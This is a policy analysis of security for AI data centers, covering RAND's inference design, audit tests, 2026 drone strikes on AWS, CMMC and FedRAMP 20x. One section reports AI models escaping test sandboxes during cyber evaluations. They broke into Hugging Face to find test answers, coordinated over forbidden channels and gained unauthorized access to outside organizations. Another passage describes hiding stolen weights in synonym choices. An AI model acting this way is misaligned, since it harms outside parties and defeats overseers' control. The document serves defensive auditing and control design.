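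### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's design is narrower. It would protect trained models, their algorithms and the data users send, in a purpose-built building. Its three main parts are strict partitioning of the system, data diodes, and formally verified protocols between the partitions.

Partitioning serves the same purpose as network segmentation. For example, the machines that receive requests could be separate from the ones that hold the weights.

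A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. The sensor can't send anything back, whatever an attacker does to the software. This makes a diode much easier to trust than a firewall, which enforces its rules in software that might have flaws.

The disadvantage is that most network software relies on replies. A computer normally waits for confirmation that its data arrived and resends the data if none comes. A diode blocks that confirmation, so the sender has to repeat the data or add extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

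An inference service also needs data to go both ways, because users send requests and expect answers. It can have one diode for each direction, but the outgoing diode could carry stolen weights as easily as answers. The protocol therefore has to specify what can pass, such as plain text up to a certain length.

Formal verification helps enforce this. Engineers write a precise description of what a component should do, then prove mathematically that the component matches it. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. But the proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the description itself or physical effects that the description leaves out.

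The SafeDocs program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, produces verified parsers, which read files and reject malicious ones (DARPA, 2025). DARPA claims that deploying them would eliminate 80% of the vulnerabilities in software that takes in data. Such a parser could stop a document that exploits a bug in the software that opens it. But it wouldn't detect a poisoned training example written in ordinary English, so it doesn't solve the SL5 draft's problem with hostile data.

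The same limitation applies to outgoing answers. An attacker inside could hide pieces of the weights in text that follows every rule of the protocol, for example in the choice between two synonyms. This would be slow, but the attacker has years. A facility that uses diodes should therefore also limit the rate of outgoing data.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Relying on proofs naturally leads to fixed software, because changing a verified component means rechecking its proof and perhaps rewriting it. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

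Emergency response is a slightly awkward choice of use case because the design's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, while emergency services also need a system that works during a disaster. A profile for that use should add an availability target and probably require a second site.

### What operators would give up

The two designs suit different stages of a model's life. A laboratory could train and study a model on an SL5 Network, but it couldn't sell access from there. A secure inference data center could serve a limited group of users, but it couldn't train the next model. Its weights would also have to come from another site, and if that were an ordinary training site, a thief could have copied them before they arrived.

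The SL5 design would be a major change for researchers. They would work in windowless rooms without phones or video calls, and couldn't look things up online from their work machines. Anyone studying a model's inner workings would have to submit each new program for testing and signing. If each approval took a day, an experiment that needed 20 attempts would take about a month.

Repairs would also be slower. Hardware in a large cluster can fail every hour, which could mean 24 visits to the hall a day. Each visit needs two authorized people and an escort for any technician without SenL-5. Someone also has to inspect the replacement parts. An operator could repair failed machines in batches but would then need more spare accelerators.

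These costs matter because multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI laboratories want more protection but try not to slow development. A laboratory that expects its rivals to use faster, less secure networks has a strong reason to postpone SL5. This makes the six-month option more attractive, since the laboratory can build the facility now and put off the most disruptive rules.

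Security engineers Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, also want to protect an AI data center from a state, but they approach the problem differently. They start with the losses that the owner most needs to prevent and use these to guide the design, before listing threats and technical controls. They identify trade-offs between the facility's mission and its protection, including how available and connected it is, how materials move through it, and how many people need to be there.

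A weakness of the SL5 draft is that it aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability but doesn't rank them. When an encryption device fails, for example, blocking all traffic protects the weights but may interrupt work at another site. The person on duty needs to know in advance which loss the company would rather accept. The choice is easier in RAND's design because it is intended for a narrower set of uses.

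### What exists in 2026

Neither plan shows that any operating facility has reached SL5. A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI laboratories could prevent a state from stealing model weights. It also warned that China could delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other components needed to repair a damaged data center. Storing spare parts would help with such delays, but shielding the building would not.

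Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers with frontier laboratories, according to a profile of her at MATS, a research training program. The agenda of a July workshop listed by NIST (2026) included the SL5 draft and a talk by an Amazon Web Services engineer on whether AI can operate in a "walled garden".

RAND is more optimistic about its own design and says that operators can build it today with proven technology. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. The two are compatible because every part can be available before anyone has made them work together. But "can be built today" doesn't mean that anyone has tested a complete facility against a state.

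Some laboratories are also working on narrower protections. Anthropic has described confidential inference, which keeps data encrypted except on servers verified as trustworthy, as part of its effort to protect weights. Gekker and colleagues warn that confidential computing wasn't designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. They propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. It would have no general-purpose software and only a small interface for requests.

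Such a module could shift much of the protection from the building to the hardware. But it is still a proposal, so a profile written now can't rely on it.

### What an auditor could test

Many individual measures are easier to test than the security level they are supposed to provide. The table gives examples from both designs.

| Claim | Possible test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves an enclave no faster than the limit | Send out a large dummy file and time it | Whether there is another route |
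| Accelerators run only signed code | Try an unsigned program on a random sample | Whether signed programs leak data in combination |
| Two encryption devices protect each link | Inspect both, then switch one off and check that traffic stops | Whether both contain the same flaw |
| Racks block electromagnetic signals | Transmit inside a closed rack and measure outside | Whether the seals will still work next year |
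| Guards respond to alarms within five minutes | Set off an alarm without warning | Whether they can stop a well-armed group |
| A link works in one direction only | Inspect the hardware and try to send data backwards | Whether stolen data can leave in the permitted direction |
| A component matches its formal description | Check the proof again and compare the installed version | Whether the description is right |

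The last test is especially useful because the auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's records. Software can recheck many proofs automatically. The auditor still has to confirm that the operator installed the verified version and judge whether the description covers what matters, which takes skill.

Other requirements need more detail. An auditor can't measure "infeasible within acceptable time scales" until somebody sets the time and the assumed size of a stolen copy. Ten of the draft's 14 entries on buying equipment and managing suppliers mainly refer to another NIST publication, so an auditor would have to turn that general guidance into tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its background checks, but not that the checks would have caught a trained spy.

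Some requirements also conflict with ordinary audit evidence. The SL5 draft bans cameras in Red Zones as part of its rule on conferencing equipment. Read literally, the ban includes security cameras, so an auditor checking that two people were always present would have to rely on door records and cameras outside the zone. A later version should specify whether wired security cameras are exempt.

Remote monitoring has a similar problem because logs are outgoing data too. If 10,000 servers each produce 100 bytes of logs a second, sending those logs out takes 8 megabits per second, eight times the 1-megabit limit. Most of the analysis would have to happen inside the enclave, with only alerts and summaries going out. An outside auditor would have to go into the Red Zone with an escort to compare those summaries with the original logs.

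An auditor can also test the six-month promise, at least on a small scale. A laboratory that claims to be ready for SL5 could convert one small enclave while the auditor watches, cut its outside connections and run a training job there with vetted staff. The auditor could then check whether the laboratory already has enough shielded space, suitable accelerators and cleared employees to convert the rest, since it couldn't finish within six months if it still had to order the accelerators.

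## Incidents of 2026 that test the threat models

In 2026, drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and AI models under test broke into other companies' systems. The SL5 draft and RAND's inference design mostly address a patient spy trying to steal model weights, and neither event involved one. The two events are therefore a good test of whether a profile assembled from older standards would have required any controls that helped.

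### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media. Iran was attacking the country in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

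The next day, AWS said drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another drone strike had landed close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, as quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disrupted or degraded dozens of cloud services, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026), and the outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026).

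The length of the outages is less clear. AWS told customers to expect a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On March 24, AWS's status page still listed services in Bahrain as "disrupted", but AWS had last updated it on March 3, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). By March 24, Reuters had also reported a second disruption in Bahrain. AWS doesn't appear to have published a date for full recovery.

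### What the older standards would have required

SP 800-53 already covers much of this. In the moderate and high baselines, its control CP-7 requires a second site that can take over essential work within a time limit the organization sets. That site has to be far enough away not to face the same threats, which NIST says include hostile attacks. But the organization can set a very long time limit, and PE-23, the control on where to build, isn't in any of the three baselines.

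The harder problem is deciding what counts as far enough away. Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power, so a customer who uses two zones can keep running if one fails. If each zone is down 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. In a war, failures are not independent. Customers reported outages in two of AWS's zones in the UAE, and the same war damaged a facility in Bahrain, several hundred kilometres away.

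A minimum distance would therefore be easy to audit but might not help. It would be better to require the operator to list the events that could disable a site, such as a regional war, an earthquake or a grid failure, and show that none of them would also disable the backup. An auditor can check the list for obvious omissions, though judging the risk of war takes knowledge that most auditors don't have.

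Operators also can't shoot down drones. Air defence, intelligence warnings and airspace control have to come from the state, so a profile shouldn't count them as the operator's controls. It can treat their absence as a reason to build elsewhere or to require a stronger backup.

An auditor could have tested and passed the generators in the UAE, but they would still have been useless once the fire department switched them off. The operator can't overrule firefighters, but it can agree with them beforehand on how to cut power to one hall at a time and who decides when it is safe to restore it. The auditor can ask for the written agreement and the record of a joint drill.

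### Recovery time as a measure

Recovery time is the time between losing a site and restoring an agreed share of its work. A profile also needs to limit how much finished work the operator can lose. For training, that loss depends on the age of the last checkpoint stored off-site.

For an AI data center, the share of computing capacity restored matters as much as the time taken to restore it. Suppose a site with 10,000 accelerators is offline for 60 days, and the operator has 2,000 similar ones at a backup site. Training may resume within a day, but at a fifth of the normal speed, it will complete only about 12 days' worth of normal work in those 60 days. Moving the checkpoint is easier than replacing the lost accelerators. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, or several times longer if it includes the extra data needed to resume training.

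The profile could require that, within 24 hours of losing any one building, the operator resume each training run at another site, on at least 20% of the original number of accelerators and from a checkpoint no more than six hours old. The numbers are illustrative. Once a year, the auditor could pick a day and have the operator restart a small run at the backup site. The auditor would also have to count the spare accelerators, or read the contract that reserves them, because a small test doesn't show that the operator has enough.

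The backup site needs the same security level as the main one because it holds the same weights, which makes it expensive. For a training site, accepting a recovery time of months may be reasonable, because the delay mainly hurts the company that owns the model. It would be much less reasonable for a site that runs models for banks or emergency services.

### When the workload is the insider

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, but they were looking for the answers to the test and had inferred that Hugging Face probably had them.

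Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions. A person taking one action a minute would need about seven working weeks to take that many.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before knowing the attack's source, according to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*. Its staff then tried to analyze the attack with a leading US model, which refused because its safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. They used an open Chinese model on their own systems instead. A profile could require operators to have an analysis tool that runs on site and to test it on real attack data before an incident.

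Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in some of the summer's cases, configuration errors left a route to the internet open while the models' instructions described a simulation. Such cases may be fairly common. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. He thinks the real number is over 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells security products.

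Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, and in these cases the insider was the workload, the program the facility exists to run. The SL5 draft names this threat, but so far its only measure against it is a limit on outgoing data. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system.

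Older standards would have helped here too. The moderate baseline of SP 800-53 requires operators to block network traffic they have not specifically allowed, give each user and program only the access it needs, and monitor their systems. The catalogue also has a control called non-persistence, SI-14, under which operators regularly wipe parts of a system and restore them from a trusted copy. UpGuard's *SI-14* explains that this limits how long an undetected intruder can stay. None of the three baselines includes SI-14, so an overlay would have to add it.

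Controls on staff, such as background checks and the threat of prosecution, do nothing to restrain a model. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses and tendencies, so if one copy finds a way out, the operator has to assume that others will. OpenAI's agents worked together through channels they weren't supposed to use.

The sample checkpoint requirement suggested earlier has a gap of this kind. It allows only "the training job and people on a named list" to read a stored copy of the weights. If the model in training can use tools that run with the training job's permissions, it can read its own checkpoints without breaking the rule. The profile should require the tools to run under a separate account with no access to checkpoint storage, and the auditor should test this from inside the model's environment.

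### The ten practices of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices mentioned earlier come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. A recent executive order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

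The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They define a near-miss as an event that could reasonably have become such an incident but didn't. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system.

Their document has no numerical thresholds for detection or shutdown, but most of its practices include something an auditor could test. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

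| Practice | Possible requirement | What remains advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | From inside an agent's environment, only approved addresses answer | How much access a task needs |
| 2. Readiness | Two drills a year, and a signed risk assessment covering every run | How much risk leaders should accept |
| 3. Monitoring | Staff notice a staged escape within 5 minutes | How to interpret a model's reasoning |
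| 4. Secure monitors | No agent can change or delete a test log entry | How to anticipate new attacks on the monitor |
| 5. Evidence | Staff can reconstruct what one agent did on a day the auditor picks | Which weights and checkpoints to preserve |
| 6. Shutdown | All agents in a test stop, and lose their credentials, within 10 minutes | Which similar agents to pause |
| 7. Recovery | The repaired controls stop a replay of the incident | How to resume training without reinforcing the behaviour |
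| 8. Affected parties | Notice within 72 hours of detection | How much of the record to share |
| 9. Government | Legally required reports arrive on time | Voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses |
| 10. The public | None | When and what to publish |

The 72-hour deadline in the table matches the one in a Senate bill for large Pentagon AI suppliers, which The Vanguard USA mentions. The deadline runs from detection, so an operator that monitors badly can report later and still comply. The Mitiga executive cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic could have met a 72-hour deadline by telling the police within three days of finding out. The deadline therefore has to come with a test of detection, such as an unannounced run of a harmless program that tries to leave its environment.

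Shutdown needs more than one test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that isolating one server may not stop agents, because they can use several tools and services at once. Stopping everything would work, but Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. An auditor could time how quickly the operator can stop one agent, then all agents that use the same model, then the whole cluster.

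For recovery, the agencies suggest replaying the incident to test the repaired controls. Since a model may act differently each time, a rerun without problems proves little. The operator should feed the recorded actions to the repaired controls and check that those controls block or report each one, which requires complete logs. The agencies also want operators to preserve weights and checkpoints where an investigation needs them. These extra copies should fall under the same access rules as the other copies.

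According to the National Law Review, the recovery practice also includes "training-safe recovery". If an incident happens during training, the operator should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. This may matter more than most of the other advice, but an auditor can't yet test it, because nobody can tell from a log what a model has learned from being stopped.

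### What a profile should change

A profile shouldn't copy the agencies' definition of a control incident unchanged. If an attacker hijacks an agent with instructions hidden in a document, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't class the event as primarily a control incident. That distinction is useful for finding the cause, but the operator won't know the cause in the first few minutes, so the same monitoring and shutdown rules should apply either way.

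The Mitiga executive also points out that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. When an agent logs in to another system, that system makes its own record, which the agent can't easily alter. A profile could require operators to keep these records separately and compare them with the agent's logs.

The practices are addressed to laboratories, but the operator of a rented data center may control the network, the servers and the off switch. One of Anthropic's problems was a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner over whether the test machines had internet access. For each test, the profile should name the party that confirms the isolation and require that party to try to reach the internet from the test machines before the model starts.

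An agent's environment should also have no route to power and cooling equipment unless the agent's job is to control it. NIST, NSA and CISA give the unauthorized use of physical equipment as an example of a control incident, and in a data center that equipment could include pumps and circuit breakers.

MeriTalk reports that NIST's planned update of its incident-response guide may have separate parts for cybersecurity incidents and for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST may also revise its guide to log management, which would be a natural place to specify what an agent's log must contain.

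## How two US federal schemes stage and audit security

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information, already has dated phases, numbered levels and a pass mark. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, has been testing a version called 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. CMMC has the longer record, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its outside audits, four months before they were due to become a regular requirement.

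### CMMC's levels and phases

CMMC covers federal contract information and controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal contract information is non-public material that the government provides or that a contractor produces for it. CUI is more sensitive and includes technical drawings and specifications. The program rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, draws on existing security standards and adds a common way to check compliance with them. Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026) gives the number of requirements at each level.

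| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST's SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited private firm, depending on the contract |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessment center |

According to SecurityWeek, CMMC Level 3 is meant to protect against advanced persistent threats, which are capable attackers who stay hidden for a long time. But CMMC levels depend mainly on the information a contractor holds, whereas RAND's security levels depend on how capable the attacker is. A CMMC Level 3 certificate therefore doesn't show that a facility meets RAND's SL3.

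The *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* rule (Federal Register, 2024) spread enforcement over four phases and three years. The table shows the schedule from MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* and what has happened since.

| Phase | Planned start | What contracts would start to require | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
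| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 certification by a private assessor | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Level 3 certification by the government | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | All applicable CMMC requirements | Suspended |

The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones on July 13, so the third-party assessments planned for November 10, 2026 did not become a requirement. On September 3, an acquisition memo directed contracting officers to remove requirements for these assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports. The pause was still in effect on November 18, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on it.

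The phases mostly changed who checked compliance. Phase 1 made contractors assess themselves, and Phase 2 would have required outside assessors. Contractors with CUI already had to meet the 110 requirements under a separate contract clause, and Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that the suspension leaves this duty in place.

An AI data center profile could copy this approach for safeguards that operators can already put in place. For example, isolating the management network could be mandatory from the start. The operator's own tests would serve as evidence in the first year, and a third party's tests after that. The approach doesn't suit requirements that take years to meet, such as shielding a data hall.

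### Why a score of 95 can fail

A Level 2 assessment starts from 110 points, one for each requirement. The scoring rule in the eCFR subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is -203.

Suppose a contractor misses one 5-point requirement, two 3-point requirements and four 1-point requirements:

110 − (1 × 5) − (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 95

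A score of 95 out of 110 is above the pass mark of 88 (80%), but a contractor with any gaps can get only a conditional status, and only if the rule allows it to postpone fixing all of them. It has to list the gaps in a plan of action and milestones, with dates for fixing them. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2025) quotes the conditions. The plan can include only 1-point requirements that don't belong to Level 1, with an exception for encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation, which carries a 3-point deduction.

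The contractor with 95 points therefore fails. Even if one of its 3-point gaps qualifies for the encryption exception, the other 3-point gap and the 5-point gap don't. Fixing all three would raise its score to 106, and it could then get conditional status as long as none of the remaining four gaps was a Level 1 requirement.

Another contractor could have 22 minor gaps, score exactly 88 and qualify. This makes sense as a security rule because one serious gap may be all an attacker needs, though it would be an odd way to rank contractors.

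Conditional status lasts at most 180 days, according to the contract rule in the Federal Register. The same rule bars contracting officers from awarding a contract to a company without a current status at the required level. Level 1 allows no postponements.

A profile for AI data centers should probably have the same two parts: a score that lets an operator and its customers follow progress, and a list of gaps whose repair nobody can postpone. An exposed management network or an unlogged copy of the weights belongs on that list, while a late routine update to one storage controller could go in the plan for later fixes.

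Two features of CMMC need changing. It lets operators postpone some requirements, but several minor gaps can add up to a usable attack route, so the assessor should check whether the postponed items affect the same system. CMMC also mostly scores a requirement as met or not met. In a hall with 10,000 servers, an operator that has missed one server could lose as many points as an operator that has missed them all, and the second operator would get little credit for fixing 9,000 of them.

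### Self-assessed and independent scores

The clearest public comparison comes from a case that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, settled for $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department's 2025 settlement announcement, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the score was actually -142. MORSECORP didn't correct the government's record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

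The two scores differ by 246 points. Reasonable disagreement about wording would not explain a difference that large, since a score of -142 means the company had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose.

Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance software company, reports that government assessors gave an even lower score, -170, to LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor with two Navy contracts. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet its security requirements.

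In a larger settlement in November, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included missing security plans and controls and inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government didn't identify a cyberattack or data breach. The alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024, so an inaccurate assessment can apparently go unchallenged for years.

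These cases show that self-assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often. Prosecutors choose contractors with serious problems, and a settlement resolves allegations without a trial. Broader evidence includes a 2019 audit in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the required safeguards, which was one of the reasons for CMMC. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, also cites a survey in which only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for an audit, though a contractor can feel unprepared without having submitted a false score.

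To check how reliable self-assessments are, an auditor would need to reassess a random sample and compare the results. A profile could require this from its first phase. Each year, the auditor might reassess one in ten self-assessed facilities and publish the average difference in scores without naming anyone. If the scores were usually close, self-assessment could remain acceptable for the less important requirements. If they weren't, the profile's owner would have a good reason to require outside audits sooner.

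If an operator has a 10% chance of being rechecked each year, one that misreported for five years would have about a 41% chance of being rechecked at least once. This may still be too low for facilities that hold frontier models. There are few enough of them that an auditor could probably visit them all.

### Cost and the shortage of assessors

Congress's audit office, GAO, had warned about Phase 2 before the Pentagon suspended it. Its March report, *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), found that the Pentagon had planning documents for CMMC but hadn't identified all the outside factors that could impede it. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* lists some of these factors, including too few assessors and costs that drive small contractors out of the defense market.

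CMMC has too few assessment firms for the number of contractors that need certification. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification. By the end of March 2026, there were 1,074 certifications and 103 authorized assessment firms, according to Secureframe. That is about 780 contractors per firm, so if each contractor needed an audit every three years, each firm would have to finish about five a week.

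The phased schedule would have spread out demand for assessors by applying the requirement only as new contracts came up. But its dates were not tied to the number of assessors. A profile could set a condition as well as a date. For example, outside audits might become mandatory on January 1 of a given year if there are enough accredited assessors to visit every covered facility within 12 months. Until the condition is met, operators would keep testing themselves, with random rechecks. The condition needs a final deadline, or a shortage of assessors could let operators avoid outside audits indefinitely.

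AI data centers have a different version of this problem: there are far fewer of them than defense contractors, but an assessor has to understand accelerator networks, firmware and industrial cooling. The tests suggested earlier for SL3 would use ten professionals for several months. If each test took four months, testing 100 facilities a year would require the equivalent of more than 330 full-time testers. Most would need skills that AI laboratories and intelligence agencies also seek.

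The estimated costs are high for a small company. The Pentagon cited US Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for each certification with an outside assessor and about $388,600 for companies that can assess themselves. The outside assessor probably isn't the main expense, since a self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much. But the companies in the two groups may differ, so the gap of about $205,000 isn't a reliable estimate of what an audit costs.

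Actual quotes can be lower. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass. That is still almost $40,000 per employee. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* carries a Reuters report that costs and long waits for audits had led some suppliers to reconsider defense work.

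The cost argument is much weaker for a large AI data center. Suppose an operator buys 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each and uses them for five years. They cost $300 million, or $60 million a year. The Small Business Administration's higher figure is about 0.2% of the purchase price. A security measure that slows the cluster by 1% would cost $600,000 a year in lost computing, about as much as one of those certifications. The operator therefore has more reason to worry about how the safeguards affect training than about the auditor's fee.

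Smaller companies would still feel the burden. A firm that repairs cooling pumps or hosts a small model for a hospital might closely resemble the defense suppliers that complained about CMMC. A profile shouldn't require the same audit for the repair firm as for the laboratory's main training site, but it does need to control what the firm's technicians can access.

### What happened during the pause

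National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that the Pentagon still enforces SP 800-171 through self-assessments and selected government assessments. It also warns against confusing Phase 2 with Level 2, which remains in use for self-assessments.

Many contractors have kept going. In a summer survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, 78.2% of respondents were still working toward certification or already had Level 2 certification from a third party, while 21.9% had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* also reports that only 23.3% of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the Pentagon, were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Redspin benefits if companies continue, and its respondents may be more interested in certification than most contractors, but the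 results still show that some large customers want an outside check.

The Pentagon's complaint about CMMC went beyond cost. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described compliance as a "point in time check" and wants the framework to be more dynamic and rely less on such checks. This is a fair criticism of an assessment repeated every few years. But it is a strange reason to rely more on self-assessment, because a company's own score also describes one moment, and the company chooses it.

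Davies also said that CMMC doesn't address how to protect a manufacturing line. According to Secureframe, its current rules require contractors to document and manage operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment), but assessors only spot-check it. Power and cooling controllers at an AI data center would fall into this category, and a profile should require them to be tested as thoroughly as the servers.

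Another complaint was that contractors often can't tell which information needs protection. At the November hearing, small contractors said inconsistent marking leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. One witness, Lyndon Lattie, said the Pentagon's reform task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

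A model owner could cause the same confusion by telling an operator to protect "sensitive model data". The operator might apply strict controls to every log and test result, or overlook the checkpoints. The owner should label the weights, checkpoints and training data when it creates them, and tell the operator which rules apply to each. Some material will be hard to separate into sensitive and non-sensitive parts. A parts maker at the hearing said that engineering drawings can't be neatly redacted, and the same is largely true of a training script that contains a secret technique.

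By October 27, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps for the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### How FedRAMP 20x replaces the annual file

FedRAMP's traditional process relies heavily on documents. A cloud provider explains how it meets each control in a baseline drawn from SP 800-53, often in a security plan hundreds of pages long. An accredited assessor tests the controls and writes a report. The provider then sends monthly updates and has an outside assessment every year. The plan may be months out of date by the time someone reads it.

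The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced 20x in March 2025. FedRAMP 20x organizes the evidence around key security indicators, short statements of results the provider has to achieve. One indicator requires authentication that is hard to intercept or impersonate, and another requires limits on traffic into and out of the provider's machines. A single indicator can provide evidence for several SP 800-53 controls.

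The provider then has to show that each result is true, preferably with software. For the traffic indicator, a program might work as follows:

1. It gets the current list of machines from the cloud platform.
2. It reads the network rules that apply to each one.
3. It compares those rules with the approved ones and records any difference.
4. It saves the result, with the time and the version of the test, in a format that other software can read.

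An assessor checks whether the program tests the right thing and whether its results are accurate. This uses the assessor's time better than reviewing screenshots of individual settings, because a sound test can cover every machine and be rerun.

FedRAMP's rules for its second pilot, published in late 2025, called for automated checks of machines at least every seven days at the Low impact level and every three days at Moderate. Things software can't test, such as training, had to be checked at least every three months.

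More frequent checks find accidental errors much sooner. If somebody leaves a port open on a random day, a yearly check will find it after about six months on average, while a check every three days will find it after about a day and a half. Neither figure applies to an attacker who can see the schedule or change the result the program reports.

The first pilot, in 2025, covered services at the Low level. FedRAMP received about two dozen submissions and approved roughly half of them within months. The traditional route usually requires a provider to find a federal agency to sponsor it first, but the pilot did not. A smaller second pilot covered the Moderate level. At the time, FedRAMP planned to open both levels more widely in 2026 and to start testing the High level in its 2027 fiscal year.

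The pilots show that providers can produce this kind of evidence and that FedRAMP can review it quickly. Establishing whether the approved services suffer fewer breaches would take more services and several years. The providers also volunteered, and companies that join a pilot for automated evidence probably already have unusually good automation.

A more serious limit for AI data centers is that the first pilot was aimed at software services running on cloud platforms that FedRAMP had already approved. The provider could rely on the platform's existing authorization to cover the building, the servers and the BMCs, which are the parts that need checking in an AI data center. An approved chatbot service could therefore do very well on its indicators even if nobody had recently examined the firmware in the data hall it depends on.

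### What carries over to an AI data center

CMMC and FedRAMP 20x would work better together than separately. A combined scheme could use CMMC's clear rule about which gaps a facility can't postpone fixing to decide which 20x test failures matter. It would also have 20x's more current test results, whereas CMMC's evidence gets old. An AI data center could check its most important safeguards every day and lose its passing status if one stays broken beyond a fixed time limit.

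Under the sample rule, BMCs must not answer connections from any network except the guarded gateway. If a program tested this every day and one BMC answered, the operator might have 24 hours to fix it. If the problem remained after that, the facility would fail regardless of its total score. The template described earlier already has fields for the coverage, threshold and checking interval, so the result only needs a common file format to become machine-readable.

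The operator shouldn't be able to change both the test and its result. Otherwise it could remove a difficult network from the test and report perfect compliance. The auditor could keep a copy of the approved program, compare it with the one running, and occasionally connect a test device that should cause a failure. If the program reports no failure, the auditor has found a problem with either the test or the report.

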